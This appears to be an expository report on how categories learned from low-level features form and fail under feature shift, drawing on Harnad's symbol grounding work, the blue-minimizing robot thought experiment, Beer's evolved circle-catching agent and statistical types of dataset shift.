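# How object categories learned from low-level features form, and why they fail when the features change

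## Sensor readings, features and object categories

An object category is a set of things that an agent treats alike, by giving them the same name or the same kind of response. The agent may be a person, a pigeon, a robot or a computer program. It has access to objects only through signals, such as light on a retina, numbers from a camera chip, pressure on a fingertip, and the changes in these as the agent moves. It computes simple quantities from the signals and learns to respond differently to different patterns. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers study how such categories form and fail. A category learned in one setting can fail in another, even when the objects are the same and only the signals have changed.

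### From the object to the response

A lemon moves along a conveyor belt in a packing plant. Its peel reflects part of the lamplight that strikes it, and a lens focuses the reflected light onto a camera chip. The chip turns the light into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A program averages those numbers over the patch where the fruit lies and measures the patch's width. If the average is yellow enough, a gate pushes the fruit into the lemon bin.

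Psychologists call the lemon itself the distal stimulus and the stimulation at the sensor the proximal stimulus. The average colour and the width are low-level features, which are quantities that an agent computes almost directly from sensor or motor signals. Edge positions and contact forces are other examples. A cue is a feature that the agent relies on to decide whether something belongs to a category. Colour is a cue in this plant, but width is not, because the program measures it without using it to control the gate. The machine's object category is whatever ends up in the lemon bin, so it includes a yellow tennis ball that falls onto the belt, even though people would not call the ball a lemon.

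The proximal stimulus (what reaches the sensor) does not determine the distal stimulus (what is in the world). *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination* gives the formula for brightness as L(x,y) = I(x,y) · R(x,y), where L is the intensity of the light that reaches the sensor from a given point, I is the illumination there, and R is the share of light that the surface reflects. A surface that reflects 80 per cent under a lamp of strength 50 gives a reading of 40, and so does a surface that reflects 40 per cent under a lamp of strength 100, so the reading alone cannot distinguish the two surfaces. Shape is ambiguous too, because a flat image has infinitely many possible three-dimensional sources. *Perceptual distortions and deceptions* traces this problem to the 18th-century philosopher George Berkeley and describes the same problem in computer vision.

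Another difficulty is that one object produces many different images. *To Cognize is to Categorize* (Harnad, 2005) gives the example of a boomerang, whose "shadow" on the retina changes size and shape as the boomerang or the viewer moves. People still see one boomerang of one size because the visual system can extract what stays constant in the changing input.

*Information Is Where You Find It* rejects the textbook starting point that an image underdetermines the scene and the perceiver has to fill the gap with prior knowledge. It instead treats perception as a well-posed problem for an animal in its own surroundings. The two sides disagree about how much of the theoretical ambiguity an animal meets in practice. This matters less for learned categories than it might seem to, because if a feature reliably goes with an object in some setting, an agent can use it there, even if something else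 could in principle have produced the same reading. Problems arise when the setting changes, because the feature may no longer go with the object.

### Learning to sort

A programmer can write the lemon rule by hand, but most categories that interest researchers are learned. In Harnad's account, a system learns by trial and error. Right and wrong outputs have different consequences, and this feedback makes errors rarer over time. His simplest case is a pigeon that gets food for pecking one key when it sees a black circle and another key when it sees a white one. The pigeon responds at random at first and later responds correctly. Harnad contrasts this with sand, which also moves differently when the wind blows differently. Sand gives the same output to exactly the same input, and none of its outputs can be an error. An agent that categorises gives the same output to the same *kind* of input,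 and it can get the kind wrong.

Feedback also determines which of many possible ways to sort objects the agent should learn. Someone may want newborn chicks sorted by sex on one occasion and by species on another, and the agent can't tell which from the chicks' appearance.

In artificial systems the learner is usually a neural network. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes it as a set of interconnected nodes with a numerical weight on each connection. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network succeeds at its task, typically because it has captured statistical patterns in the training data. No one writes down the rule the network follows, and it is hard to work out after training. If a network trains on photographs in which every lemon is yellow and every lime is green, colour alone separates the two perfectly, so a perfect score doesn't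 show whether the network uses shape or size at all.

A category is easy to confuse with a feature, a name or an individual. A feature is a property an agent may use to sort things. Roundness is a feature, while apples are a category whose members are round. A name is a label, and an agent can have a category without a name for it, as the pigeon does. One thing can also have many names, each for a different category. Harnad points out that the same table is also furniture, hardwood and a piece of handiwork. Recognising an individual, such as one's own dog, means picking out one particular thing on different occasions. Harnad treats this as much the same task as recognising a category, since the viewer has to sort the dog's many appearances from those of everything else. The two can still fail separately. After a drastic haircut, the owner may not recognise the dog as Rex but will still recognise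 it as a dog.

### When the features change

A feature shift is a change, after learning, in the spread of feature values or in how the features go together with the objects that the agent sorts. If the packing plant replaces its white lamps with warmer ones, every fruit reads yellower and some limes cross the threshold. If a new supplier sends limes that have ripened to yellow, the lamps are as before, but a yellow reading no longer separates lemons from limes. (Statisticians have formal names for such cases, which come later.)

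Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, collects real cases in which the data a model receives differ from the data it learned from. A medical model learns from the patients of a few hospitals and is then used in many. A bank uses a model to decide on loans, and applicants adjust their details to suit it, so using the model changes the data it receives. An image classifier seems to recognise cows perfectly but fails on cows away from their usual surroundings, because it had learned that grass predicts "cow". Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that works in the learning conditions but is not tied to the category outside them. A stable feature keeps the same relation to the category across all the conditions under consideration.

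### The blue-minimising robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay by Scott Alexander, describes an imaginary robot that has one response to one feature. The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It repeatedly moves forward and sweeps the camera around while its program computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the blue area, and moves on. The program does nothing else. The robot doesn't learn, so it is simpler than the other agents in this report, but it has the same chain from object to sensor reading to feature to response.

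Someone watching the robot would say that it destroys blue objects. It might be a surgical robot that targets cancer cells marked with blue dye, or the Department of Homeland Security might have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. In either case, the description predicts what the robot will do.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The blue value stays low as the camera passes over the projector, then crosses the threshold at the hologram, and the laser fires through empty air. This happens on every visit. A machine that worked to reduce the amount of blue in the world would shoot the projector. Alexander then supposes that the robot has a side module with human-level intelligence, and that someone teaches this module what a hologram projector is. The robot still fires at the hologram, because the program that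 controls the laser has not changed.

His other case is a lens that inverts colours, so that blue things look yellow to the camera and yellow things look blue. The robot keeps firing at whatever gives a high blue reading, so it now shoots at yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. It does not compensate by targeting things that now look yellow, and it does not resist the person who fits the lens unless that person is wearing blue.

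The table shows this for idealised pixel values from 0 to 255 and a threshold of 200, both chosen for illustration. The lens subtracts each value from 255.

| Object | Red, green, blue without lens | Laser | Red, green, blue with lens | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue uniform | 0, 0, 255 | fires | 255, 255, 0 | does not fire |
| Yellow coat | 255, 255, 0 | does not fire | 0, 0, 255 | fires |
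| Grey projector | 128, 128, 128 | does not fire | 127, 127, 127 | does not fire |
| White sheet | 255, 255, 255 | fires | 0, 0, 0 | does not fire |
| Black boot | 0, 0, 0 | does not fire | 255, 255, 255 | fires |

The last two rows go beyond Alexander's story. White light contains plenty of blue, so a threshold on the blue value alone makes the robot fire at white paper even with an ordinary lens. "It destroys blue objects" was therefore a good description only of a robot with an ordinary lens in a place with no white things or holograms. Under those conditions, "it fires at whatever gives a high blue reading" predicts the same behaviour, so watching the robot can't show which description is right. The predictions differ when a hologram produces the reading without a blue object, or when a different lens changes which objects produce it.

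Alexander's own conclusion is stronger. He thinks the mistake began with the name "blue-minimizing", because the robot is not minimising anything: it executes a behaviour, and the goal belonged to the people who built it. Patching the description with exceptions for holograms and lenses would, he says, be like overfitting a curve. But giving the robot a goal would not remove the difficulty. In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai imagined a robot that does have one. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and prefers grids with less blue. Dai then asked what this robot wants, given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. (Later writers have asked whether a robot could revise such a goal for itself.)

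### Sorting, reference and understanding

People who disagree about machines like this robot are often asking different questions. One is whether the robot sorts objects correctly, which engineers can determine by counting once someone has set the standard. If the Department wants blue-uniformed terrorists shot, its engineers can record how many the robot hits, how many it misses and how many other things it fires at.

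When the blue value passes the threshold, the robot enters an internal state that might stand for blue light at the camera, for blue objects, for terrorists, or for nothing at all. Philosophers call the link between an internal state and what it is about referential grounding. Whether the robot made a mistake in the hologram room depends on what its state is about. The state was accurate if it is about blue light at the camera, since that light was there, but false if it is about blue objects. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives an example that shows why a theory of reference has to allow for error. Joan glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her thought were about whatever causes thoughts of that type, it would be about cats-or-small-foxes, and she could never be wrong.

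Whether the agent understands anything is a separate question, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately set aside. They argue that the internal states of some language models can be about things in the world, but that such grounding is probably not enough by itself for understanding. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they read and write. Alexander's side module is a useful warning because it understands holograms perfectly well, yet its understanding has no effect on what the laser does.

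An agent can sort objects perfectly while it remains unclear what its categories refer to. Before the hologram and the lens are introduced, the robot may hit every blue uniform and nothing else, but that record fits "blue light", "blue surfaces" and "terrorists" equally well. Likewise, the pigeon's correct pecks do not show whether its category is of black circles or of dark patches. A change in features can help, because the candidate categories then apply to different things and the agent's behaviour shows which one it follows. Philosophers still dispute whether behaviour is enough to settle reference.

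### Robust to what?

A category is robust to a feature shift if it still picks out the same objects afterwards, and brittle to that shift if it does not. Whether a category is robust has no definite answer until the shift is stated. If the terrorists change the cut of their uniforms but keep the colour, the robot still hits them, because its program doesn't use shape. Its category is robust to that change but brittle to a colour-inverting lens.

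*Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) applies the term in the same relative way to whole systems, calling a system robust if its performance changes little when some aspect of the task or environment changes. A self-driving car might be robust to a new destination, or to major roadworks near it. The paper cautions that some changes make the task itself harder, so that even the best possible system would do worse. This matters when interpreting experiments. In near darkness, a blue uniform and a black boot give almost the same reading, and a robot that confuses them may be doing as well as any robot with that camera could.

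Hornischer proves that one natural safeguard against these failures, a single safety margin for every input, cannot work. The margin requires that whenever a model classifies an image as a 2, it also classifies every image within some fixed distance as a 2. The proof assumes that small steps can lead from any realistic image to any other through realistic images only. If the model classifies one realistic image as a 2 and another as something else, a path with steps shorter than the margin connects them. The model must then classify each image along the path as a 2, including the last, which is a contradiction. It can therefore meet the requirement only by classifying every realistic image as a 2 or none of them.

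Hornischer considers letting the margin vary from input to input. The proof doesn't apply to this version, but he thinks it is too weak and finds a notion based on probabilities more promising. The robot example shows why one margin will not fit every case. If a uniform reads 255, the robot will still fire at it after it loses a fifth of its brightness, but a uniform that reads 201 will drop below the threshold when a cloud passes.

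## How an agent learns to sort objects: Harnad's proposal and two simulated agents

The lemon gate and the blue-firing robot follow rules that somebody wrote. A learner has to find its rule from examples, and if it also uses words, it has to connect each word to the right things. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed that one process does both. His proposal was a sketch with no experiment behind it, but it specifies that a learner picks up features good enough to tell apart the things it has had to tell apart so far. Two later simulations make this concrete. In one, neural networks learn names for simple shapes and then learn further names from words alone. In the other, an agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, and its designer later analyzed it to find out which feature it relied on.

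### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad compares a purely symbolic model of the mind to someone with no first language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one string of meaningless characters only leads to another, and the search never arrives at what any of them mean. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for such a learner. He thinks someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, since code-breakers have deciphered ancient scripts using their first language and their knowledge of the world.

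A symbol, in this strict sense, is a token with an arbitrary shape, such as a mark on paper or an event in a computer. Explicit rules determine how tokens combine, based only on their shapes. People can interpret the result as a payroll or a chess game, but the machine would combine the tokens in the same way if nobody did. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how a symbol's meaning can belong to the system itself rather than to the people who read its output.

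Defenders of the symbolic view, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning when something connects them to the world "in the right way". Harnad thinks this reply leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved, because it doesn't explain how to make the connection. A camera gives a computer pixel values, but the computer still needs a way to find the horses in them. If every word in the dictionary already had a working link to its objects, we would have little need for the definitions.

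### Icons, filters and names

People can look at two horses and judge whether they are the same and how much they differ. Harnad calls this kind of comparison discrimination, and it doesn't require knowing what either input is. People can also look at a single animal and call it a horse rather than a mule or a donkey, which he calls identification.

Harnad proposes that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are internal copies of the proximal stimulus that preserve its shape. To compare two horses, the system lays one icon over the other and measures how much they differ, without needing an inner observer to look at them.

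Icons aren't enough to identify an object, however. A horse casts a different shape on the retina from every angle and distance, and the shapes of horses shade gradually into those of mules and donkeys. A full copy of the input doesn't mark the boundary between them. Harnad allows that icons might be enough in a world where every category was very different from its neighbours. In the actual world, a filter has to discard most of the icon and keep only the features that distinguish horses from things that could be mistaken for them. He calls these invariant features, and he calls the filter's output a categorical representation.

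Evolution may have supplied some of the filters, but it could hardly have anticipated every category people would need, so people must learn most of them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could do this learning if it were trained on icons and feedback about their names. The link between the word "horse" and horses is then purely causal, running from the animal through light, the retina and the network to the name, so no interpreter has to supply it.

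Even so, "horse" doesn't yet mean anything on this account. It is a response that horses reliably set off, and a collection of such responses is "just an inert taxonomy". Names become symbols when the system can combine them into statements about what belongs to what. The standard example is:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who can identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could use this string to recognise one at first sight. The new word needs no training examples of its own, because the words that define it connect it to the world. "Zebra" can then help define further words. Harnad thinks combining words in this way could generate the rest of a language once a basic set of names is connected to the world.

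Harnad sets two tests for whether a system's symbols have the meanings that people read into them. The system must meet the formal definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe all the objects that its symbols refer to. Passing both would not guarantee that the system has meaning in the sense of subjective experience, but he thinks no test could come closer to guaranteeing it.

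### Good enough for the alternatives met so far

No learner meets all the objects that its symbols refer to. Three years earlier, Harnad (1987) had worked through the consequences in *Category Induction and Representation*. He describes a machine that has to tell trees from animals in tidied-up pictures. It calls anything with one leg or none a tree and everything else an animal. The rule works until the machine meets a stork standing on one leg, a tree with a split trunk, or a table. Someone can patch the rule each time, but the patches only cover cases that have already turned up and never add up to the essence of a tree.

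In his other example, Russian mushroom pickers distinguish an edible mushroom from a poisonous toadstool that looks just like it except for its spots. This shortcut works in Russia, where the spots are a stable feature. Some of the pickers emigrate to the United States, where one variety of toadstool has spots that wash off in the rain. The same visual input that indicated a safe mushroom in Russia can now come from a deadly toadstool, so the pickers have to start taking the weather into account.

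Harnad calls the set of things that a learner has to tell apart the context of a category. The features that a learner needs depend on this context, so every category remains provisional. For example, a learner that picks mushrooms only has to distinguish them from the toadstools it is in danger of picking. *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* argues that learning would be impossible if the learner had to distinguish mushrooms from every other plant, animal, object and abstract idea, because the search for distinguishing features might never end. The limited context lets the learner finish, but the features it learns can fail in places where the toadstools are different.

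As with the yellow lemons and green limes, more than one rule usually fits the examples. The tree-and-animal machine could count legs alone, or combine the count with the ratio of a figure's perimeter to its area. Feedback can't distinguish between these rules until one of them produces an error.

Some psychologists doubt that categories rest on invariant features. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, they hold that the members of a category may resemble one another in overlapping ways, or resemble a typical member, without all sharing any one feature. Harnad replies that if people sort birds from other things without error, some set of detectable features must be enough to tell them apart, even if people can't name those features. He lets such features be negative, conditional, probabilistic or of the form "this or that". This makes his reply hard to refute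 but less informative, because almost any consistent sorting then counts as following a feature. To find out which features a particular learner uses, someone still has to test the learner on new cases.

### From "horse" to "zebra"

If "zebra" inherits its link to the world from "horse", it also inherits the faults in that link. Suppose a learner grows up on a farm with horses, cows and sheep, and learns to identify horses by their manes, which always works on the farm. The learner then hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and visits a zoo. A striped hyena has a mane along its back and stripes on its flanks, so the learner calls it a zebra. The mistake comes from relying on a mane to identify horses, since the definition and the learner's grasp of stripes were both correct.

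When "zebra" is defined as a horse with stripes, the learner misses every zebra that its "horse" filter misses, because both parts of the definition have to hold. A false alarm from the "horse" filter carries over only if the animal also has stripes. A male lion therefore counts as a horse on this learner's rule, but never as a zebra. Misses also accumulate. If the "horse" and "stripes" filters each catch 90 per cent of zebras, and their misses are independent, the combined rule catches 81 per cent. If a word is defined through several such layers, the learner could miss many of the objects it covers even though each basic filter seems reliable.

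The learner also has trouble noticing the error, because it learned "horse" from examples with feedback but learned "zebra" from a sentence, and nobody corrected it on any zebras. The inheritance does have one advantage: repairing "horse" also repairs "zebra", because the definition of "zebra" stays the same. Harnad argues more generally in the 1987 chapter that a change in the features behind one symbol can in principle change the meanings of all the others.

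### Categorical perception as a measurement

If a learner filters its input in this way, training should change which things it finds similar. *Categorical Perception* (Harnad, 2003) describes the standard psychological test for this. People rate how similar pairs of stimuli are, or say whether they are the same, before and after learning by trial and error to sort the stimuli into categories. Researchers call the result categorical perception if pairs within a category become harder to tell apart or pairs from different categories become easier to tell apart. People can't be tested before they have a category they were born with, so for those categories researchers compare the judgements with the size of the physical differences instead.

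The effect first attracted attention in speech. "Ba" and "pa" differ in how soon the voice starts, and a synthesiser can produce all the steps between them. Alvin Liberman and colleagues reported in 1957 that listeners hear one or the other and nothing in between. Liberman proposed that listeners match each sound to the mouth movements they would use to produce it, and that a mouth can't produce the intermediate sounds. But infants show the effect before they can talk, and so do chinchillas. Later experiments produced it by training people on visual stimuli. The effect is also weaker than Liberman thought. People can hear differences between one "pa" and another, but these seem smaller than equally large differences between a "ba" and a "pa".

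In an artificial network, researchers can measure the distances between internal states directly instead of relying on similarity judgements. With either method, a positive result shows that a category boundary affects how similarly the learner represents objects, but not which feature defines that boundary. One learner might separate lemons from limes by colour and another by shape, and both could show the effect equally strongly.

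### Learning a name from other names

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (2000), tested the zebra idea on ten small neural networks. The pictures measured 50 by 50 pixels and showed a circle, an ellipse, a square or a rectangle. Each shape came in eight sizes and eight positions, for a total of 256 pictures. Each network received them through a "retina" of 7 by 7 units. Each unit responded to a round patch 11 pixels across and gave most weight to the middle of the patch. The input also had six units for names, four for the shapes and two for the words "symmetric" and "asymmetric". The input passed through a hidden layer of five units to an output layer with the same layout as the input.

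The networks first learned to respond to any circle with the largest circle, to any square with the largest square, and so on, over 10,000 passes through the pictures. In another 2,000 passes they learned to give the name of the shape as well. For the next 1,000 passes they received only pairs of names, such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and had to reproduce both. The new words "symmetric" and "asymmetric" never appeared with a picture during training.

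The researchers tested the networks on pictures without names. The networks gave the right shape name 97 per cent of the time and the right new word 92 per cent. A comparison group had skipped the stage with the shape names, so "circle" had no meaning for these networks when "symmetric" was introduced. They scored 15 per cent on shape names and 63 per cent on the new words.

Categorical perception appeared inside the networks too. Each picture produced a pattern of activity in the five hidden units, which the researchers treated as a point in five-dimensional space. The spread of each shape's points fell from 0.315 before training to 0.200 after the first stage and 0.172 after naming. Over the same stages, the average distance between the centres of different shapes rose from 0.15 to 1.14 and then to 1.16. Most of the change came from sorting the pictures, and the names added little.

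The gap between 92 and 63 per cent is less certain than it looks. The paper's statistical test treats 2,560 namings as independent, but a network usually got all 64 pictures of a shape right or all of them wrong. Eight of the ten networks passed on the new words, compared with three of ten in the comparison group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07 for this difference. Cangelosi and colleagues explain the comparison group's three passes by noting that, after the first stage, circles already lay closer to squares, and ellipses to rectangles, than any shape in one pair did to any shape in the other. The new words followed this existing division, so the researchers call the category somewhat "prepared".

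The word "symmetric" can also be misleading, since ellipses and rectangles are symmetric about two axes. Circles and squares differ from them in being as tall as they are wide, and a network could have attached the word to that or to something else that the retina passed on. The experimenters chose the label, and their test didn't identify which feature the networks used.

Some of the individual networks don't fit the idea that a new word such as "symmetric" works through an old one such as "circle". One network named only 12 per cent of the ellipses correctly but gave the right new word for all of them. Another named every circle and square correctly but got the new word wrong every time. Neither result should occur if the system looks up the new word through the old one. In these networks, names and pictures share the same five hidden units, so a new word can become linked to whatever pattern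 those units produce.

In another of the paper's simulations, new networks learned the names "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from pictures. They then learned "zebra" from the names "horse" and "stripes", and "sportoise" from "turtle" and "spots". Eight of the ten networks correctly named at least half of the pictures of each new animal, though they had never seen either one before. None of the ten comparison networks did so for both animals.

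The paper gives the overall scores as 83 per cent against 7 per cent. The second figure doesn't fit the paper's results for single networks, where the comparison group averages about 61 per cent on zebras and 10 per cent on sportoises. Four networks in that group scored 100 per cent on zebras and zero on sportoises, as a network would if it called everything a zebra. It is therefore fairer to count the networks that got both animals right, and that count, eight against none, is better evidence for Harnad's proposal than anything in the experiment with shapes. Riga, Cangelosi and Greco later obtained a similar transfer from the names of properties to the names of whole objects, in a network that formed its groupings before it learned any names.

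Small networks, at least, can therefore link a name to pictures through other names. None of these tests included a feature shift, and the shape test used the same pictures the networks had trained on. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the networks recognized a "circle" or "horse" by a cue that would fail elsewhere.

### An agent that catches circles

Randall Beer built a simulated agent that has no words and only two kinds of object to sort, because he wanted something simple enough to analyse completely, including its body and surroundings. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) describes a round body 30 units wide that slides left and right along the floor while objects fall towards it one at a time. The agent should catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its only input comes from an eye made of seven rays that fan out upwards over an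 angle of 30 degrees. Each ray gives a stronger signal the closer the object it hits, and no signal if it hits nothing.

The circles are 30 wide. The diamonds are squares standing on one corner, with sides of 30, so they measure 30 × √2, or about 42.4, from corner to opposite corner. A circle fits exactly inside a diamond, and the two differ only at the diamond's corners.

Fourteen simulated neurons control the movement. Seven take the signals from the rays, five in the middle connect to one another, and two drive the motors. Each follows this equation:

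τᵢ · dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron i, and Iᵢ is the signal from its ray if it has one. The sum is the total input from the other neurons. Each wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, gⱼ and θⱼ set how easily the sending neuron becomes active, and σ keeps its output between 0 and 1. The number τᵢ sets how slowly neuron i responds. Because of this delay, the agent's movement depends partly on what its rays met a moment ago.

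Beer used a program to choose these numbers. It tried out many sets, kept the better ones, varied them slightly and tried again. It scored each set on 24 trials by where the agent ended up, giving high scores for finishing close to a circle or far from a diamond. The score did not measure corners, curves or width. Seven of the fourteen runs produced agents that scored above 90 per cent, and Beer analysed the best of these agents.

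That agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 further trials with random starting positions. In a separate set of 1,000 trials, it scored 99.38 per cent on diamonds but only 95.08 per cent on circles. The circles it handled badly mostly started in two bands of positions between the 24 used in evolution, so even a small change in where a familiar object started could make the agent perform badly.

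The agent first moves underneath the falling object, then swings from side to side below it. For a circle, the swings get smaller until the agent stops underneath, and for a diamond, they end in a large movement away. The agent's seven rays give a very coarse picture, and early in a trial it would be hard to tell the two shapes apart from a single snapshot. Beer thinks the swinging makes the small differences between them larger. Some theories of perception go further and treat such movement as part of perception itself. The agent swings because its neurons respond with a delay, so it passes the object's center each time before its new readings take effect. When Beer made the middle neurons respond faster, performance dropped sharply.

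To find out when the agent settles on a response, he also swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. He found no single moment. A swap at one time changed the outcome, a slightly later swap did not, and an even later one changed it again. The response became stable only when the agent had nearly completed it.

### What the agent had learned

To find the boundary between the agent's two categories, Beer made shapes that lie between a circle and a diamond. If R is the distance from an object's centre to its edge in a given direction φ, the hybrids follow the formula:

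R(φ; α) = (1 − α) · R_circle(φ) + α · R_diamond(φ)

At α = 0 the object is a circle and at α = 1 it is a diamond, the only two shapes the agent had met during evolution. The agent caught most hybrids with α below about 0.3 and avoided most of those above that. Beer then compared pairs of hybrids whose α differed by 0.1, and the agent's responses differed most for pairs near 0.3.

Beer takes the two results together as a demonstration of categorical perception. They are weaker evidence than the before-and-after experiments with people, because he measured the difference between the objects in a pair by how often the agent caught each one. Any agent that switches sharply from catching to avoiding will show a large difference at the point where it switches, whatever happens to the similarity of its internal responses to the objects. The results do establish where the boundary between catching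 and avoiding lies.

Oddly, the agent starts catching again at an α of about 0.85, where the objects are nearly diamonds. A smaller peak in catching appears near 0.6.

The next experiments showed that the agent relies mainly on an object's width. Beer took a circle and added the diamond's left, right and bottom corners in every combination. (The top corner is out of the agent's view.) A corner on either side, which makes the object wider, was enough to make the agent avoid it. The bottom corner, which points straight at the agent and adds no width, made almost no difference. Beer then varied the widths of lines, wedges, ellipses, diamonds and hybrids. They all gave much the same curve, with the boundary at an average width of 33.1 and the odd peak at 40.3. The boundary moved slightly with the kind of object, so how far an object sticks out towards the agent also has a small effect.

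The hybrid results roughly match these widths. A hybrid's width is 30 + 12.43α, so it rises from 30 at α = 0 to 42.43 at α = 1. The boundary at α = 0.3 therefore corresponds to a width of 33.7, and the peak at α = 0.85 to a width of 40.6. Both are within about half a unit of the averages for all the shapes, as expected if the agent responds to width and hardly at all to shape.

The agent catches some wide objects as well as narrow ones, as the peak at a width of 40.3 shows. Beer's explanation starts with the agent's swings, which make the object repeatedly cross the middle of its view. There is a zone straight ahead where the readings, if they stayed constant, would bring the agent to a halt. If a crossing falls far enough inside this zone, the agent stops and catches the object. With a circle this happens at the fourth crossing. A wider object enlarges the zone and moves it further up, so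 it reaches earlier crossings, and near a width of 40 the agent stops at the third. At other widths, readings that push the agent away take effect first. Beer reasoned that still wider objects should be caught at the second crossing and then at the first. He tested diamonds up to 100 wide and found both.

| Width | Object | Response | Crossing at which catches occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | circle used in evolution | catches | fourth |
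| about 33.1 | any of the tested shapes | boundary | |
| about 40.3 | any of the tested shapes | catches more often again | third |
| 42.4 | diamond used in evolution | avoids | |
| about 47.7 to 54.5 | enlarged diamond | catches more often again | second |
| from about 59 | enlarged diamond | catching slowly increases | first |

The agent would thus catch some diamonds far wider than the ones it evolved to avoid. It evolved on tests with only two widths, 30 and 42.4, so its responses at all other widths are by-products of whatever mechanism worked for those two.

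The agent's response also depends on an object's height. Beer held objects still at fixed distances instead of letting them fall. At a vertical distance of 75, the agent moved under a circle and away from a diamond, as usual. At 50, it moved under the diamond and away from the circle. This reversal never appears in a normal trial because by the time an object gets that close, the agent is already underneath it or well out of the way. The shapes and widths were the same, but the responses reversed because the objects no longer fell steadily, as they normally did in the agent's world.

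Beer searched the network for a part that detects circles or corners and found none. He also found no combination of neurons that stands for width, even though width largely controls the behaviour. The agent fits one half of Harnad's account very well, since its cue separates the two alternatives it met but fails on others. The other half, a filtered internal representation of the category, is much harder to find here. An agent can evidently sort objects by a feature without any identifiable internal state for that feature. Whether it is *mistaken* when it dodges a wide circle depends on what, if anything, its states represent.

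### Fitzpatrick's replication

Beer analysed a single agent and noted that a comparison across many agents remained to be done. *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an undated course paper by Fitzpatrick at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides a small part of that comparison. Fitzpatrick evolved new agents from Beer's original 1996 description of the task, and treats Beer's own agent as not yet analysed. Coursework carries less weight than a journal article, but the paper's main experiment is simple and the result is clear.

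Beer suggested in 1996 that the agent might distinguish "smooth" from "pointy". Fitzpatrick tested this by swapping the widths of the circle and the diamond. The agent then treated a circle 42.4 wide as a diamond and a diamond 30 wide as a circle. When the widths were equal, it responded to the two shapes almost identically. It approached objects between about 20 and 30 wide and moved away from narrower and wider ones. All the agents that Fitzpatrick evolved for this task relied on width in some way.

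The agents detected width in different ways. Fitzpatrick's main agent used two of its seven rays. When it passed under a circle, one ray lost the object before the other picked it up, and under a diamond the two signals overlapped. By artificially changing the length of this gap, Fitzpatrick could shift the agent's behaviour all the way from approach to avoidance. When the rays detected only whether an object was present, not its distance, the agent sorted as before and was only slightly less efficient at catching. A change of shape could alter its response only during a limited period, whereas the response of Beer's agent could change until very late. The agents worked very differently but came to use the same cue, which suggests that the cue came from the task. Width separated the two objects perfectly, and seven coarse rays could easily detect it.

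Fitzpatrick tried to fix this by making the widths equal, so that only shape could separate the objects, but had limited success. The best agent eventually turned towards circles and away from diamonds, but it did so by arriving at a set distance from the object at a set time and then drifting one way or the other on small differences in its readings. Fitzpatrick describes it as not particularly robust. Fitzpatrick thought circles and diamonds of many different sizes would have been a better training set, but evolving an agent on them took more computing power than was available. The attempt therefore doesn't show that such a network can't use shape. Another variation, in which all the objects were circles and some wriggled as they fell, did produce an agent that caught the steady ones and avoided the rest.

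## What happens to a learned category when feature statistics change

When Fitzpatrick swapped the widths of the circle and the diamond, the agent swapped its responses. Changing the shapes' colours would have had no effect, because the agent's rays could not detect colour. The damage from a feature shift depends on which feature changes and how heavily the learner relies on it. If the features are simple enough, researchers can calculate that damage exactly.

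### Kinds of shift

The warmer lamps in the packing plant change the sensor's readings, and the yellow limes change how the objects look. The correlation between features can also change. For example, the plant might receive as many yellow fruit and as many pointed fruit as before, but the pointed ones are no longer yellow. The mix of objects can change too, if lemons become rare or tennis balls appear on the belt.

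Statisticians instead classify shifts by which probabilities change. Let X stand for an object's features and Y for its category. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Some feature values become more or less common, but an object with given features is still as likely to belong to each category. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. In a label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when the proportion of lemons in a supply of fruit drops from half to one in a hundred but the lemons look the same as before. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as with the yellow limes.

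These definitions overlap. A label shift also changes P(Y | X), because when lemons become rarer, a fruit of in-between colour is more likely to be a lime. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) counts any change in P(Y | X) as concept shift, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) mostly keeps the term for cases where P(X) stays the same.

The four changes in the plant also don't match the statisticians' types one to one. Warmer lamps change P(X), but they also change P(Y | X), because some limes now give readings that only lemons used to give. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that moving all the readings in one direction can be enough to cause concept shift. Tennis balls cause a covariate shift if their readings are unlike those of any fruit, and a concept shift if their readings are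 like those of lemons.

Without labels, it may be impossible to tell label shift from covariate shift, as *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes. Suppose yellow readings become more common. Under label shift, the plant should accept slightly greener fruit as lemons, because any borderline fruit is now more likely to be a lemon. Under covariate shift, it should keep its current threshold.

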